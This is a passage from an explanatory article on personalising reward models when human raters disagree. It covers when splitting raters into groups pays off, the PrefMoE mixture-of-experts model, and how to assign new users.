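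*d*²/4 + 4/*n* > 8/*n*, or *d* > 4/√*n*.

With 100 judgements, *d* must exceed 0.4, which is enough to change a 50% preference to 60%. With 10,000 judgements, it need only exceed 0.04. In practice, splitting needs more data than this, because a reward model has to learn much more than one weight and some raters will end up in the wrong group. If the groups aren't real, *d* is 0 and splitting only adds error.

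As with MiCRo, a reward model with several components doesn't necessarily keep rater groups apart. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, trained four reward "experts" on people's conflicting judgements of robot movements. Their model had the highest average score in each of three sets of robot tasks, though not the highest score on every task. But it combines the experts according to the movement, not the rater, so a movement gets the same combined score even when two raters disagree about it.

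A developer who trains separate models for rater groups must also decide which one a new user should get. The user may never have rated anything, and her age or country is a poor substitute for her preferences. The developer could ask her what she prefers or learn it from a few of her choices.

Movva and colleagues show a more limited option, which is to keep one reward model and adjust only the weight for paragraphs. This lets the developer personalise format without personalising politics. It also requires no groups, so a rater whose preference falls near the middle doesn't have to belong to either side.
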